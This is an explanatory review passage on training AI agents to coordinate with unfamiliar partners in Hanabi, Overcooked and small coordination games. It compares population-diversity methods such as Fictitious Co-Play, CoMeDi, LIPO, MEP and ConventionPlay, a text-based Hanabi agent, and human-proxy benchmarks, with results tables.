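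*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview by the method's developers, reports strong results in Overcooked with both unfamiliar AI partners and people. The method does not specify a population size, and Gessler and colleagues used only eight runs, or 24 policies, in their version.

Lucas and Allen criticise Fictitious Co-Play because it relies on a varied population but does not measure or enforce this variety. Agents trained from different seeds may learn the same convention, and earlier checkpoints mostly add differences in skill. A half-trained Hanabi agent might score 12 with its own final version just because it makes mistakes. Practising with such a partner helps an agent deal with weak partners but doesn't necessarily teach it another convention.

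Nekoei and colleagues offer a way to separate skill from convention. They require every partner to be strong, meaning that it scores well with at least some other agent. Among n strong partners, the diversity is

D = 1 − (average cross-play score between different partners) / 25.

D is 0 if all partners play perfectly together and 1 if they always score nothing.

Hyperparameters can change D without changing skill. In experiments by Forkel and colleagues with α at 0.05, lowering λ_GAE from 0.9 to 0.5 barely changed self-play scores but raised D from 0.02 to 0.68, although the higher value is very noisy. An engineer who wants varied training partners might therefore choose settings that would be very bad for zero-shot coordination.

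This shows that a setting can change how much seeds differ, but not that each value of the setting leads to its own conventions. None of the population experiments described here varied learning rate, batch size or α to test this. The 16 network designs in the pool of Nekoei and colleagues come closest, but their effect on conventions is hard to separate from that of the seeds.

### Comparing sources of variety

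Several methods try to create different conventions directly. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) contrasts Fictitious Co-Play with CoMeDi, which trains new agents to score badly with earlier ones. An agent could do this by deliberately playing badly with any unfamiliar partner, so CoMeDi adds training to prevent it. LIPO also trains agents to be incompatible with one another, while MEP rewards randomness across the whole population.

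*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) tested all four in three small tasks. In a matching game, players try to choose the same action out of eight in each of 20 rounds. In a rendezvous game, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they share the work of building an object in one of five ways. The table gives scores with partners who each follow a single convention, when every convention gives the same reward. Scores are percentages of each task's reward range, averaged over five seeds.

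| Source of training partners | Matching game | Rendezvous | Task-Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and checkpoints (Fictitious Co-Play) | 95.2 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| LIPO | 95.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| CoMeDi, with the usual final training | 68.9 | 80.2 | 38.2 |
| MEP | 69.4 | 52.1 | 78.9 |

Fictitious Co-Play, which relies on different seeds and checkpoints, matched or beat the methods designed to create variety. But the comparison was uneven, since Fictitious Co-Play had 30 or 40 runs per task and the other methods had between 5 and 20. With only five to eight conventions to find, 30 or 40 seeds may well cover them all, but Hanabi has far more conventions.

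Training runs with different seeds can also miss conventions that are hard to discover. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game with four equally good conventions, one of which allowed six actions while two allowed only one each. Most self-play runs found the convention with six actions. The researchers grouped the runs by their cross-play scores and gave each group equal weight when training a new agent. This raised the agent's score by up to 40 per cent when it played with partners from all four conventions equally often.

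### When both partners can adapt

Population training usually produces a follower, an agent that waits to see what its partner does and goes along with it. This can fail if the partner is a follower too. In Task-Relay with equal payoffs, Sriraman and colleagues tested an agent trained by the five-level K-level method of Cui and colleagues. It scored 87.6 with partners who followed one convention but only 8.6 with partners who could adapt, because each player kept waiting for the other to commit.

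ConventionPlay adds adaptable partners to the training population. It first trains agents in self-play and sorts them into conventions by their cross-play scores. It then trains adaptable agents, each with partners from only some of the conventions. The final agent trains with both groups. It can't tell at the start which conventions a partner knows, so it has to test the partner and steer towards the best convention they can both follow.

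The next table covers the task versions in which each convention gives a different reward. A score of 100 isn't possible here because many partners can't follow the best convention.

| Task | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
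| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The gains with adaptable partners are large, though in the matching game the original version of CoMeDi came close, at 48.1. The researchers built these test partners with the same procedure as the training partners, which favours their method, but the results with hand-written adaptable partners followed the same general pattern.

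Testing a partner takes time. With a fixed partner in the matching game, ConventionPlay agents tried other actions for three to six rounds before giving in, compared with one to three rounds for most other methods. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss of 0 to 5 per cent with fixed partners, but the loss was larger in the version of Task-Relay where only some conventions earned higher rewards. There ConventionPlay scored 74.3, about 9 per cent below the best competing method's 81.3. In Hanabi, testing a partner could do even more harm, because a misunderstood hint can lose the team a life or a card it needs.

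### Changing how agents see the game

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained an agent called R3D2 by self-play, without a varied population or a list of symmetries. Standard Hanabi programs present the game as a long string of bits and give the network one output for each possible action. R3D2 instead receives a written description of the game and of each legal action. A small language model turns both into numbers, which the network combines to score each action. The same network can therefore play in games of two to five players, even though the number of possible hints changes with the number of players.

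In two-player Hanabi, R3D2 agents from different runs scored about as well together as in self-play. When agents from different runs were paired, a version with text descriptions but the usual fixed list of outputs did better than ordinary Q-learning, though not as well as R3D2. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text helps because situations that differ only in colour have nearly the same description, which makes it easy for an agent to treat them alike.

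R3D2 also cooperated better with off-belief agents than the other self-play agents did. When paired with ordinary Q-learning and Other-Play agents, it scored higher than off-belief agents did. Sudhakar and colleagues take this as evidence that R3D2 is more flexible. But R3D2 learns by Q-learning in self-play, so its conventions may just be closer to those of the other Q-learning agents. A version trained on all player numbers at once did better with partners trained by other methods than the version trained on one player number, perhaps because it had seen more varied play in training. These rankings are tentative because each method had three seeds.

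If the result holds up, it complicates the dispute over testing, because two firms could both say they use Q-learning with self-play and get very different cross-play scores if only one firm's program describes the cards in words.

### Human partners

People are the clearest example of partners who don't share an agent's training method. Tests with human players are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained agents on a large collection of human Hanabi games to stand in for them. Researchers can test their own agents with these proxies in two- and three-player games. The proxies run on a controlled system and can't be downloaded, so nobody can train directly against copies of them. Dizdarević and colleagues also limited their release of human games to 3,079 to encourage methods that need little human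 data.

A good score with a proxy does not guarantee a good score with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths of human Overcooked players with those of models trained on human play, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour. The Hanabi proxies may have a similar gap, in which case an agent could do well with them and still fail with players whose conventions were rare in the training games.
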